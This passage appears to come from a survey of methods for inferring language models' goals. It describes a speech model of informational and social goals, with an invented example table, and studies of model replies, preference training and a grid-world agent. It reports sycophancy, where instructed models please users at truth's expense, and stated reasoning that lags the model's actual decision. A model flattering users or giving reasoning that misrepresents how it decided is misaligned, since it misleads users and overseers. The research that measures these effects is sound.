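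In the speech model, a speaker balances three goals. The *informational* goal is to let the listener work out the true opinion. The *social* goal is to make the listener think the opinion is favourable. The *presentational* goal is to appear to strike a certain balance between honesty and kindness. Murthy and colleagues estimate a weight for each goal and the balance the speaker wants to project, which ranges from 0 (pure kindness) to 1 (pure information).

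The table shows how the weights affect the choice of reply when a cake deserves one star. The numbers are invented, and the scores omit the presentational goal for simplicity. Each score is the informational weight times the logarithm of the probability in the second column, plus the social weight times the average in the third.

| Reply | Chance listener infers one star | Average stars inferred | Score, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Score, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score, weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
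|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| "Not amazing" | 40% | 2.4 | −0.25 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| "Amazing" | 1% | 4.8 | −2.72 | 0.10 | 2.92 |

A single reward of 0.74 for "not amazing" would show only that the speaker favours that reply. The separate weights also show that it is a compromise between two goals, and the model of the listener shows why an indirect reply can serve both. Researchers can then ask which goal changed when a model's replies change. However, the total score is still a reward, and researchers chose its terms in advance.

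Murthy and colleagues applied this method to commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Models that reasoned briefly before answering projected a balance that was 0.23 more informational, on the scale from 0 to 1, than models that didn't reason. More reasoning made no significant further difference. Some of these comparisons were between different models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

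Telling the models to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected direction, and more than the same instructions did in people. When told to make someone feel good, the models projected kindness and put a high weight on appearances, but low weights on information and the listener's feelings. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth. The result is only a first check because these models were instructed to please, and Murthy and colleagues suggest testing models that developers have deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

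One study followed two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, through preference training with two datasets and two algorithms. The inferred weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or algorithm, and Qwen's weight on information stayed higher than Llama's throughout.

The estimated weights had an average squared error of 0.03 on replies that Murthy and colleagues had not used for fitting, compared with 0.06 for random weights. The weights therefore carry some information, but random weights are an easy baseline to beat. Other goals might describe the models better, and multiple-choice answers about cakes and poems are very different from ordinary conversation.

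### What the results support

These studies support claims about which replies a model favours in the settings tested. If a recovered reward ranks less toxic text higher, an auditor can say that the model favours such text on similar prompts. The auditor would need more evidence to say what the model will do with a different kind of request, or in a long task where each action affects the next. All the rewards above score a complete reply to a single prompt, so they don't describe how the model arrives at that reply.

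In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how gpt-oss-20b chose its moves in a grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used maximum entropy IRL to estimate how much the model valued each state, and separate classifiers to infer its belief about its location from its activations.

The estimated values predicted 29.2 per cent of the model's moves in new states when it had to answer immediately, and 45.2 per cent when it could reason first. Random guessing among the four directions would predict 25 per cent. Reasoning also brought the moves closer to what the estimated values and beliefs recommended, even though the classifiers became less certain of the model's position. In three examples, the model's output correctly identified a wall in its way, but the model moved into the wall anyway. Wrong moves therefore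 do not necessarily result from wrong goals or a misreading of the grid.

Okcu and colleagues tested when the model chose a direction by interrupting its reasoning at many points and forcing it to pick one. The preferred direction changed six times on average, then typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the model also stated a decision in its reasoning, the preference nearly always settled first, typically 523 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's move followed the inserted text. Editing the model's internal activations had much less effect, even where a classifier could read the relevant information from them.
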